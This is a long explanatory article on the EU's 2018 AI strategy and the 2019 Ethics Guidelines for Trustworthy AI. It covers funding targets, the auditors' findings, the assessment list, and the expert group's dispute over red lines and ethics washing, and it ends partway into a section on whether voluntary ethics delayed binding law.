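# The EU's 2018 AI strategy and 2019 AI ethics guidelines: the policies Natasha Lomas reported on

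## Who is Natasha Lomas, and what did the EU's 2018 AI strategy propose?

Natasha Lomas is a Europe-based technology journalist who spent more than a decade as a senior reporter at TechCrunch, an American news site about start-ups and the technology industry. She was covering European technology policy there when the EU wrote its first policies on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and carries out EU policy, published the EU's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. A group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission followed it with the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Neither document had legal force. The EU's binding law on AI, the AI Act, took effect from August 2024, and people disagree about whether the voluntary phase prepared that law or delayed it.

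Lomas covers technology policy, privacy and data protection, and the accountability of algorithms, among other subjects, according to The Org's *Natasha Lomas*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts. She has also worked for silicon.com and CNET UK and freelanced for the Guardian and the BBC. She later became Tech Editor at Euractiv, a Brussels news organisation, where she has managed a team of policy reporters. She probably still holds that job, since Resilience Media, a publication that lists her as an editor-at-large, and MWC Barcelona's *Natasha Lomas*, a conference speaker's biography, both describe it in the present tense. The Org's profile lists the job among her past positions but still gives it as her title in the heading. None of the three pages is dated, but the Resilience Media page must be from after May 2025, because it mentions that a colleague left TechCrunch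 that month.

What follows rests on the documents themselves and on other people's reporting, without consulting the text of anything Lomas wrote about them.

### A paper that binds nobody

The Commission issued its strategy as a "communication", which is not among the legal acts, such as regulations and directives, listed in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *Atypical acts*, an explanation on the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, places communications in a residual category of mostly political texts and gives their usual purpose as presenting a new policy programme. A company cannot break a communication, and no authority can fine anyone under it. It does not bind the Commission either. In a position summarised on the legislative database Parltrack, the European Parliament held that a declaration of intent creates no obligation to enact the rules it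 announces. The Commission's promises of April 2018, including those about funding, were therefore political commitments.

The strategy had political backing. In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of the national governments meet, had asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the strategy appeared, 24 of the then 28 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign that day. According to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the signatories agreed to work together on the main questions AI raised, beginning with Europe's competitiveness in research and deployment. The declaration too was an "informal agreement", according to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), a comment from HIIG, a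 Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

### Twenty billion euros, mostly from other people

The Commission wanted to raise investment in AI and get more businesses and public bodies to use it, to prepare people for the changes in work that would follow, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework".

The European Commission began its argument for investment by comparing private investment in AI across regions. Using figures from the consultancy McKinsey, it put the 2016 totals at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. At the midpoints of these ranges, investment in North America was more than five times that in Europe, and investment in Asia was nearly three times as high.

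For its target, the Commission used a wider measure, combined public and private spending on AI research and development, which it estimated at €4–5 billion in the EU in 2017. This was a rough estimate, not a sum of spending on individual AI projects. AI took about 13% of the Commission's own research budget for information and communication technologies, and the Commission assumed that governments and companies spent a similar share of theirs on AI. Business accounted for about €4 billion of the total.

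The goal was then "at least EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020". The Commission calculated this as a total over three years, or around €7 billion a year. If spending had stayed at its 2017 level, the EU would have reached €12–15 billion over the same period, so the target called for perhaps €5–8 billion more. After 2020, the goal rose to more than €20 billion a year for a decade, nearly three times the annual rate planned for 2018–2020. The Commission added that this later goal did not pre-empt any decision on the EU's next long-term budget.

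The Commission's own contribution was about €1.5 billion over 2018–2020, from the research programme Horizon 2020. This averaged €500 million a year, an increase of around 70%. The Commission expected that money to bring in another €2.5 billion from existing partnerships with industry in robotics and big data, for a total of €4 billion, a fifth of the target. The other €16 billion or so had to come from national governments and companies outside the partnerships, and the Commission made the total conditional on their making "similar investment efforts". A 70% rise on €4–5 billion gives roughly €7–8.5 billion a year, so the Commission seems to have set its target by applying its own 70% increase to everyone else's spending. The only national pledge it cited was France's €1.5 billion over five years.

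Part of the money was meant to spread the use of AI. In 2017 a quarter of large EU companies used big data analytics, but only a tenth of small and medium-sized ones did. The Commission planned an "AI-on-demand platform", a single place where any organisation could find data, computing power and algorithms. It wanted organisations to reach the platform through the existing network of more than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs. In the Commission's example, a small maker of metal car parts could ask the regional hub for advice, and experts would visit the factory, study the production process and propose a way to improve it with AI. The Commission also proposed to open up more public-sector data, such as traffic and weather records, for companies to reuse.

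### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined all this in a special report in May 2024. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the Commission nearly met its €1.5 billion target for its own spending in 2018–2020, but fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for 2021–2022 because the successor research programme started late.

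In its formal replies, the European Commission (2024) disputed the second figure, counting more than €3 billion for 2021–2022, over twice what the auditors had found. The two sides probably counted different things, since the Commission added up calls for proposals across two programmes and used a new, finer system for tagging AI work inside projects. The auditors had asked for one consistent way of tagging AI funding across the whole EU budget, which might have settled such disputes, but the Commission rejected this as too burdensome.

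The European Court of Auditors was harsher about the €20 billion target. It called the investment targets vague and outdated, since nobody had revised them after 2018, and found it unclear how much each member state was supposed to contribute. Without national shares, no government could be held responsible for a shortfall. The auditors therefore recommended national targets. The European Commission rejected the idea, arguing that countries would crowd into fashionable fields such as generative AI and duplicate one another's work instead of pooling expensive computing power. That argument has some merit, but it doesn't solve the accountability problem. The Commission did agree to reassess the EU-wide target, and conceded that the 2018 figure "can no longer serve as a benchmark".

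The auditors also cited estimates that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, leaving the EU over €10 billion behind. On its own, this is weak evidence against the strategy, because American companies were raising their spending for their own reasons and €500 million a year from Brussels could hardly have offset it. The auditors' findings about EU-funded projects bear more directly on the policy. The Commission had not significantly increased private co-financing, on which the €20 billion depended. Science|Business reported that AI projects under Horizon 2020 produced an average of 0.65 patent applications for every €10 million spent, against 0.87 for the programme as a whole. The on-demand platform and the testing facilities were also slow to arrive. The Commission described them as fully operational as of March 2024, almost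 six years after it had announced them.

Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, wrote about the subject again in the ECA Journal (2026), the court's magazine. By then, about one in five EU companies used AI, though the share varied widely between countries. Of the 20 member states that had answered the auditors' survey, nine had a specific budget for their national AI strategy. Kozlovs also saw the 2018 funding design repeated on a larger scale in InvestAI, which the Commission launched in 2025 with a goal of €200 billion by 2030. The EU would provide €20 billion of this. The rest again depends on governments and private investors, and he could not tell whether, how or when they would provide it.

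### Jobs and skills

The second aim got less money and fewer commitments, mainly because education and labour policy belong to the member states. The European Commission admitted that it could not quantify AI's effect on employment. It cited a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that digitisation had so far automated mainly middle-skilled jobs but AI might hit lower-skilled workers harder. The Commission wanted governments to teach everyone basic digital skills and to retrain people whose jobs were likely to change or disappear. It also wanted more AI specialists, at a time when at least 350,000 IT jobs were vacant.

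Much of the funding the strategy cited already existed, including €2.3 billion for digital skills from the European Social Fund over 2014–2020. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helped workers made redundant when production moved abroad, and one of the Commission's new plans was to extend it to people who lose their jobs to automation.

### Ethics first, law "if necessary"

For the third aim, the European Commission promised draft AI ethics guidelines by the end of 2018, as "a first step to address ethical concerns". They would cover the future of work, fairness, safety, security, social inclusion and the transparency of algorithms, as well as AI's effect on fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Companies, universities and civil society organisations would all contribute to them. The Commission named several voluntary codes as models, including the Asilomar principles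 (drawn up at a 2017 conference of AI researchers) and ten principles from an international trade union federation. It did not say what would happen to an organisation that ignored the guidelines.

In the passage that matters most for the later quarrel, the Commission wrote that self-regulation could provide "a first set of benchmarks", but that public authorities had to make sure the rules for AI respected the EU's values and fundamental rights. It would therefore watch developments and "if necessary" review existing laws. People who wanted binding law could see a commitment here, since the guidelines were only a beginning. But the Commission set no date for the review and did not say what would make it necessary, so others could see grounds to expect delay. In a footnote, it added that any new rules would have to pass its "Innovation Principle", a set of tools for keeping legislation friendly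 to innovation.

Meanwhile it relied on laws the EU already had or was about to apply. The most important was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would start to apply a month later, on 25 May 2018. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except in certain situations, and a right to meaningful information about the logic involved when such decisions are made. These rights are enforceable, which makes them stronger than guidelines, but they cover only personal data and fully automated decisions. They may not apply to a system that only advises a human official, and they don't address injuries caused by a factory robot.

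That question is liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, a producer must compensate consumers for damage from a defective product even if the producer was not at fault. The European Commission saw that advanced robots and connected devices might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they were put into operation, which makes it harder to say what counts as a defect and who should pay. The Commission left this unresolved but promised guidance on interpreting the directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules, both by mid-2019, with help from an expert group. Agence Europe's news report on the launch, *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, listed liability among the questions still pending. The commissioners did dismiss legal personhood for robots, which a member of the European Parliament had floated the year before. "I don't think my vacuum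 cleaner needs human rights," said Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for the digital single market, as quoted in Science|Business' *EU to boost artificial intelligence research spend to €1.5B* (2018).

*Policy Brief*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found no new legislative proposal in the strategy and summed it up as funding for research, "clear social goals and more thinking about everything else". That summary is a little unfair to the Commission, which also urged EU lawmakers to quickly adopt bills already before them, such as the Cybersecurity Act. But the ethics guidelines were the only text specifically on AI that the Commission, in the legal part of the strategy, promised to deliver before the end of 2018. It assigned the drafting to the expert group it appointed that June.

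## What do the 2019 guidelines ask for, and how were they meant to work?

The Commission named the group's 52 members on 14 June 2018. Its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), described them as representatives of academia, business and civil society. They had until the end of the year to draft the guidelines and until March 2019 to finish them, and they also had to write the Commission a report on policy and investment. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, called the timetable very short for a group of that size and reported that some members had criticised it. A Commission expert group on digital change in the labour market also had nine months, but only nine members.

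The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. A six-week public consultation brought in more than 500 comments, and representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019.

The group's rules called for consensus, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, though the first page includes a note that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. According to Smuha, members disagreed most about whether to list artificial general intelligence (AI able to learn any intellectual task a human can) among the ethical risks, and they were still arguing about it in the last hour of their last meeting.

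The final text appeared on 8 April 2019. On the same day, the Commission issued a communication that supported the guidelines' seven main requirements and encouraged everyone who develops or uses AI to apply them. The Commission has around 700 expert groups, and their reports rarely become the subject of a communication, which needs the agreement of every commissioner's office and every department. However, the Commission was treating the guidelines as unfinished from the day of publication, since it said the communication's purpose was to launch a pilot to test them in practice.

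### From three parts to seven requirements

The guidelines are for "AI practitioners", meaning people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, but not consumers and other end users. The draft referred to trustworthy AI "made in Europe". After the consultation, the group widened this to all AI applications in Europe, wherever their makers are based.

The group defined trustworthy AI as having three necessary parts. It must be lawful, complying with all applicable laws. It must be ethical, respecting ethical principles and values even where the law doesn't require it. And it must be robust, both technically and socially, because a well-intentioned system can still cause harm. Hiring software that works as its designers planned could fail the ethical part if it treated some applicants unfairly.

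The draft had two parts, one covering fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles and the other covering technical robustness. Many commenters objected that the first part mixed up law and ethics, so the group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and "lawful" and "ethical" became separate parts. Other critics argued that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. The group responded by extending the term to the people and processes around an AI system.

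The first chapter sets out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means being open about what a system does and able to explain its decisions. The experts based these on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, partly because human rights were common ground for such a mixed group. They disagreed about a principle of beneficence, or doing good, which is not among the final four.

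In the second chapter, the group turned the principles into seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page where the Commission hosts the document, has short definitions of them, which come to roughly this:

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and a human should supervise the system, whether by stepping in on individual decisions, monitoring it as it runs or deciding when to use it at all.
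2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should withstand attacks, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect people's privacy, look after the quality and integrity of their data, and control access to it.
4. Transparency: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and organisations should be able to trace its decisions and explain them in terms that suit the audience.
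5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit everyone, including future generations, and developers should consider its effects on society and the environment.
7. Accountability: someone must be responsible for the system and its results, auditors must be able to examine its algorithms, data and design, and people it harms need a way to get redress.

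Some of this was already law. The GDPR, for instance, covered much of the third requirement.

The third chapter is the assessment list, which breaks each requirement into questions an organisation can ask about its own system. The group revised the list in 2020 and recommended starting with a separate check on fundamental rights. One sample question in AI HLEG's *Fundamental Rights*, part of the web version, is "Does the AI system potentially negatively discriminate against people" on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability or age? The next is "Have you put in place processes to test and monitor for potential discrimination"? A company could truthfully answer yes to the second question even if its tests were poor, so the list is better at getting people to think about a problem than at showing they have solved it.

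### When principles conflict

Software that predicts where crimes will happen might prevent harm, but it might do so through surveillance that reduces people's privacy and autonomy. The draft included too little guidance on such cases, and the group added a section on trade-offs after several commenters asked for help. Under the guidelines, developers should identify which principles or requirements conflict, weigh them against each other, and document what they decided and why.

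The group considered some rights, such as human dignity, absolute and ruled out balancing them against other goods. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

The developer judges whether a trade-off is acceptable, and usually has a financial interest in the answer. The guidelines provide no common scale for comparing, say, a loss of privacy with a gain in accuracy, and no outside body has to read the documentation. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product and both say they had followed the guidelines.

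### No legal advice and no penalties

The group made lawfulness one of the three parts of trustworthy AI but did not explain how to achieve it. It assumed that organisations would obey the laws that applied to them. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* repeats the group's disclaimer that the guidelines give no guidance on lawfulness. The guidelines are not legal advice, and they create no legal rights or obligations towards third parties. A rejected job applicant might therefore be able to sue an employer under discrimination law, but not for ignoring the guidelines.

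There is also no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. Smuha considered criticism of the group on this point "misplaced", since the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make binding rules. That is a fair defence of the experts, but it doesn't explain why the Commission chose non-binding guidelines. The same experts later recommended that the EU consider binding rules for some uses of AI, in their policy report of June 2019.

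Because no one enforced the guidelines, they had to work by being useful. Smuha wrote that the group set out to produce more than another list of principles, because following voluntary guidelines could otherwise turn into "an empty PR-exercise". The assessment list was meant to prevent this by giving engineers and managers concrete things to do, so much depended on the quality of its questions.

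### The pilot and the 2020 revision

The experts were not sure the questions were good enough. They had planned to test the list on a few real uses of AI before releasing it, but ran out of time. They also doubted that one set of questions could suit every kind of system, even if the same principles applied to all. They therefore proposed a pilot, and the Commission agreed, giving them until 2020 to produce a better version.

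The pilot opened on 26 June 2019 at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance, an online forum on AI policy that anyone could join, and closed on 1 December. It was open to all public and private stakeholders, and EUbusiness reported that companies from other countries and international organisations would also be involved. Participants could fill in an online survey or post comments and examples of good practice on the forum, and the group selected some organisations for in-depth interviews. There were fifty interviews, according to DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*, and the survey had two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people.

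AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reported that more than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time the pilot opened. A few days before it closed, the law firm Reed Smith's *Is your AI trustworthy?* reported over 450 registered stakeholders. The European Commission later counted more than 350 participants. If the last two figures are comparable, perhaps a fifth of those who signed up never sent any feedback. The participants were all volunteers who probably cared more about AI ethics than the average company. Their feedback could show where the list was confusing, but not whether a reluctant company would use it.

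AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* sorts the complaints into four areas: feasibility, content, structure, and how the list related to existing rules and good practice. The group put no numbers on them, but its changes suggest what people disliked. It shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, reworded others more clearly, and cut back on adjectives that were open to interpretation. It also let users skip questions made irrelevant by their earlier answers. Perhaps the most telling change was a clear distinction between legal obligations and recommendations. The group had already separated law from ethics in its definition of trustworthy AI, but it seems that people working through the original questions could not always tell the two apart.

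The revised version, usually called ALTAI, came out on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. It was for organisations that buy AI systems as well as those that develop or deploy them. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that it was still voluntary and that organisations could add or ignore elements. There was also no certification scheme, so a company that had answered every question carefully had no official way to prove it to customers and less reason to make the effort.

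### How widely have organisations used the list?

No count of the organisations that have used the list since 2020 was found in the sources consulted, which include studies of it from as recently as 2025. The closest available figure is the number of pilot participants, who tested the earlier version.

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) ranks the list among the earliest and most widely recognised frameworks for assessing trustworthy AI. But recognition among researchers is weak evidence that companies use it. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) found that toolkits for trustworthy AI had multiplied, but that little research had examined how practitioners use them while developing software.

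One worked example is *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), in which eight researchers from universities and industry applied ALTAI to SMIRK, an advanced driver-assistance system. All eight had first read the guidelines and joined workshops in the SMIRK development project. Two studied the system's documentation and drafted the answers, two others helped refine the draft, with particular attention to ethics, and the remaining four reviewed it from an industrial perspective. The example shows that a team can apply the list to a real technical system, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since few small companies could spare eight people with backgrounds ranging from ethics to automotive engineering.

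Later researchers have faulted the list for reasons that might discourage companies from using it. *E-LENS* (2025), citing an earlier review, notes that it ignores how much progress an organisation has already made on AI ethics and lacks practical recommendations for industry. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports criticism that ALTAI has no criterion for assessing the answers and leaves businesses to judge themselves. ALTAI was designed for self-assessment, so the objection to businesses judging themselves is an objection to choosing a voluntary tool. The missing criterion is a separate weakness, because even an honest company could finish the questions without knowing whether its system was good enough.

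The guidelines' ideas are easier to trace than the use of their questions. The same 2024 survey used the seven requirements as the categories for its review of the field. In May 2019, a month after the guidelines appeared, the OECD published AI principles that also used the term "trustworthy AI", and 42 countries adopted them. Smuha took this as confirmation that the group's framework was sound. But she also noted that the Commission and several of the group's members had sat on the OECD's expert group, so the confirmation is not entirely independent.

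## Why did a member of the expert group call the result ethics washing?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities in the expert group and signed the guidelines, as did every other member. He attacked them in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel within a day of their publication. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* extracts the article in English. In it, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

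He told a conference of university leaders in Paris that by "ethics washing" he meant that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his remarks. His claim about the companies' motives is hard to prove, but much of his case was about things that are easier to check, such as who sat in the group and which passages disappeared.

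Olle Häggström (2019) quoted more of the newspaper article in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and agreed with it. Metzinger called the guidelines' legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of abstract principles "at least acceptable", but he thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

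The case studies may be missing simply because the group ran out of time. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, its commentary on the December 2018 draft, that the group had planned versions of its assessment list for medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving cars, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The group then didn't have time to test even the general list.

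Although others found the text vague, Klöver and Fanta called it "remarkably concrete" in *No red lines*, a report on the dispute that AlgorithmWatch published in English. They cited, for example, the demand that developers assess a system's effects on rights such as freedom of expression before they build it. Both judgements can be true because the group was specific about how to build an AI system but much less specific about which systems nobody should build.

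Metzinger called the guidelines the "best in the world" in comparison with the United States and China, which he said had nothing comparable. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a critique published in the same law journal as Smuha's account, Molavi Vasse'i (2019) counted more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines by that autumn. The Beijing AI Principles, from a country the critique describes as a surveillance state, listed much the same values. If the lists were that similar, the abstract principles did little to set the European text apart, and its claim to be the best rested on its legal basis and practical detail.

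### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that robust AI would just help an unethical government or company behave unethically more effectively. He concluded that the phrase was really about developing future markets, and that the ethics debate served as decoration for an investment strategy.

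He was right that robustness alone is no protection, since accurate face recognition would be more useful to a secret police force than inaccurate face recognition. However, such a system could still fail the group's tests of lawfulness and ethics, and the final definition already covered people as well as machines. His remaining objection is mostly to a label, though a label on a product can still mislead customers.

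Metzinger later softened his criticism a little. In 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who had also been a member of the group, wrote *Und was ist mit der Ethik*, a newspaper article about the Commission's next policy paper on AI. They repeated that calling a technology trustworthy raised "fundamental conceptual problems", but they also called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

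### Half the seats

By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Trade associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Molavi Vasse'i put the consumer and human rights members at fewer than ten, so the count depends somewhat on how one classifies people.

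Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, considered the group "too industry-dominated". She told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP in effect had three voices. They were its AI expert, Markus Noga; Digitaleurope, a trade association to which SAP belonged; and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Yet the group had no academic expert on data protection.

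Smuha defended the group's mix of members, arguing that companies were included because they would have to apply the guidelines voluntarily, and that no stakeholder group could impose its views because the group worked by consensus. Molavi Vasse'i replied that diversity also requires a balance between the voices.

The consensus rule is a weaker safeguard than Smuha suggested. It stops a bloc from forcing wording into the text, but it also makes it easier for a bloc to keep a proposed prohibition out. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but half the seats would have been enough to deny the other side a simple majority. Industry members therefore had the power to block red lines if they acted together, though the seat count doesn't show whether they did.

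### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting the red lines. These were uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever their benefits. The two held several workshops and proposed ruling out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

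There is separate evidence that such a list existed. Freshfields, which had taken part in the group's workshops, reported that a leaked early draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft that AI HLEG published on 18 December 2018, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. The heading changed before the public consultation, so none of the 500 or so comments can have caused the change.

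All four subjects remained in the final guidelines. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* quotes the final wording on scoring and weapons, and Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission* describes the warning about biometric identification. Smuha lists covert AI among the remaining concerns.

| Subject | Metzinger and Bergmann's proposal | December 2018 draft | Final text, April 2019 |
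|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Rule out research | A concern; support for the European Parliament's resolution, with a note that such weapons could reduce collateral damage | A concern; support for a binding international ban |
| Citizen scoring | Rule out | A concern if done without consent and against fundamental rights; ideally a way to opt out | A concern if it violates fundamental rights; ways to challenge and correct discriminatory scores |
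| Identifying people automatically | Rule out face recognition for this purpose | A concern where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justifies it | Still a critical concern |
| Covert AI | Rule out | People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine | Still a critical concern |

Metzinger was right that the red lines had gone, but the final text was not weaker than the December draft on every point. The words "without consent" disappeared from the heading on scoring, which if anything widened the concern. The group also came close to a red line on weapons. Petitjean, in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, reported that the final document supported the European Parliament's call for a legally binding instrument to ban them. But that was a request to governments, and the guidelines contained no instruction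 for developers to stop developing them.

Metzinger also complained that there were "no more non-negotiable ethical principles" in the document. Taken literally, that goes too far, since the group treated some rights as absolute. But it did not name the uses of AI that would violate them, so a developer could accept a right as absolute and still decide that their product didn't violate it.

Metzinger said that numerous industry representatives had pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl named one of them, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whose 65 large corporate members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that the text presented AI favourably and that the term "red lines" disappeared. Digitaleurope declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Molavi Vasse'i gives the same account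 but cites Metzinger's newspaper article for it, so does not independently confirm it.

Two members who attended the meetings blamed industry, and the organisation they accused did not deny it. This is reasonably good evidence, even though both members had been on the losing side, but it is weaker evidence of why industry members objected. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche*, Metzinger acknowledged that industry had one good argument against high ethical standards, that innovative research would move to countries with lower ones. On weapons, he recalled that some members wanted restrictions while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. A member could sincerely object on either ground without wanting to delay regulation.

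Industry members did not block every prohibition. In June 2019, according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, the expert group recommended a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring, one of the uses Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out.

### The long-term risks

The other deletion is harder to blame on industry. In the December draft, a short section on "potential longer-term concerns" gave three examples: artificial consciousness (AI systems that have subjective experiences), artificial moral agents (which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them), and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

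The group explained the worries in footnotes. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights of their own. If machines were moral agents, it could be harder to hold humans responsible for what the machines did. A self-improving system might drift away from human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. In the draft, the group called all this speculative but argued that even a very unlikely event deserves some research if the harm could be very great. It also labelled the section "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

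The consultation did not resolve the disagreement, because the commenters were as divided as the experts. In the final guidelines, the group reduced the section to a footnote, where it recorded that some members saw such developments as possible long-term risks but many others "consider this unrealistic".

Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. They do not say who told them this, and their article includes no response from Dignum, Floridi or the group's chair. They also mention that Floridi had recently wanted to join Google's ethics board, which is a link to industry but does not show that Google's interests shaped his opinion of artificial consciousness.

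Smuha confirms part of this account without naming anyone. She wrote that on the most controversial points, including artificial general intelligence, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. They widely accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but could not agree on whether these particular developments counted as such risks. This fits the report about Dignum and Floridi better than a simple story of industry against ethicists. It is less useful as a defence on the red lines, because Smuha's two examples of such disputes were general AI and the principle of doing good.

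In *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger wrote that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed artificial consciousness in 2019, and that the topic was now everywhere. He cited an argument by two other researchers that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 was much higher than 0.1%. This low threshold is close to the draft's original reasoning, which never depended on the danger being likely, so members who called the scenarios unrealistic were not really answering the draft's argument.

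### Did the debate buy time?

Häggström agreed with Metzinger that industry used ethical debates to buy time, so Metzinger was not alone in his disappointment. But Häggström was not a neutral judge, because the two had worked together on text for the guidelines late in the process and none of it reached the final version.

The clearest sign of delay was in the group's policy recommendations, which were to cover possible new laws. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the ethics guidelines in time. Work on ethics therefore did displace work on law for some months. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the proposals, and preliminary talks had already become heated because Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws.

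Still, the reason given for the interruption was the Commission's deadline. The lost time also seems modest. In December, the group expected to deliver the recommendations in May 2019, and it published them on 26 June. Klöver and Fanta thought the pause served Digitaleurope well. Perhaps it did, but that does not show that Digitaleurope caused it.

Smuha rejected the idea that ethics was being used as a substitute for law. She pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the Commission had never declared a moratorium on new ones. The group had also said in the guidelines that they were not intended to replace regulation or deter anyone from introducing it. That statement proves little, since a group that hoped to delay regulation could have written the same thing.

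Pachl called non-binding guidelines "far too little", a complaint that did not depend on anyone's motives. She wanted a debate about whether existing law protected consumers, covering, for instance, who would be liable if several companies contributed to a faulty product and whether people had a right to know if they were talking to a machine. Metzinger also wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised".

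The evidence about the companies' motives is mostly Metzinger's testimony. In the 2021 interview, he said that large companies wanted only voluntary commitments and staged pseudo-debates to buy time. He also recalled open threats to leave Europe if the EU began to regulate, though he did not name the companies. Such threats would show that some companies opposed binding law, but not that they helped write the guidelines in order to prevent it. A company might dislike regulation and still want usable advice for its engineers.

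Metzinger made a similar charge against Facebook, which had given the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for a new centre on AI ethics. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, told Times Higher Education that it had "no obligation" to Facebook and that the outcome is what counts in ethics, whatever a company's motives. Lütge had an interest in taking this position because his centre had just accepted the money. But judging by outcome is a reasonable test for the guidelines too, since a sincere process could delay a law as much as a cynical one.

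Metzinger represented about 850 universities, and his proposals would have sent them money and influence, though that does not make his criticism wrong. He wanted universities to take over the debate from industry. He also wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics and to give every major European university a professorship in AI ethics, 720 in all. The group did not ignore him, since it included the professorships in its June 2019 recommendations.

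By 2020, he was directing more of his anger at the Commission, which had published its next AI policy paper without waiting for the group's final results. Members learned of the paper from the press. He and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 had been "nothing but a fig leaf". This accusation differs from the one about industry because the Commission had chosen the members, asked for non-binding guidelines and decided how much of the experts' advice to use.

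## Did voluntary ethics delay binding law or prepare it?

Scholars were arguing about ethics washing before the guidelines appeared. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology chose ethics as the soft option, and that ethics had taken over the role of industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at the AI company Google DeepMind stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with DeepMind without a legal basis.

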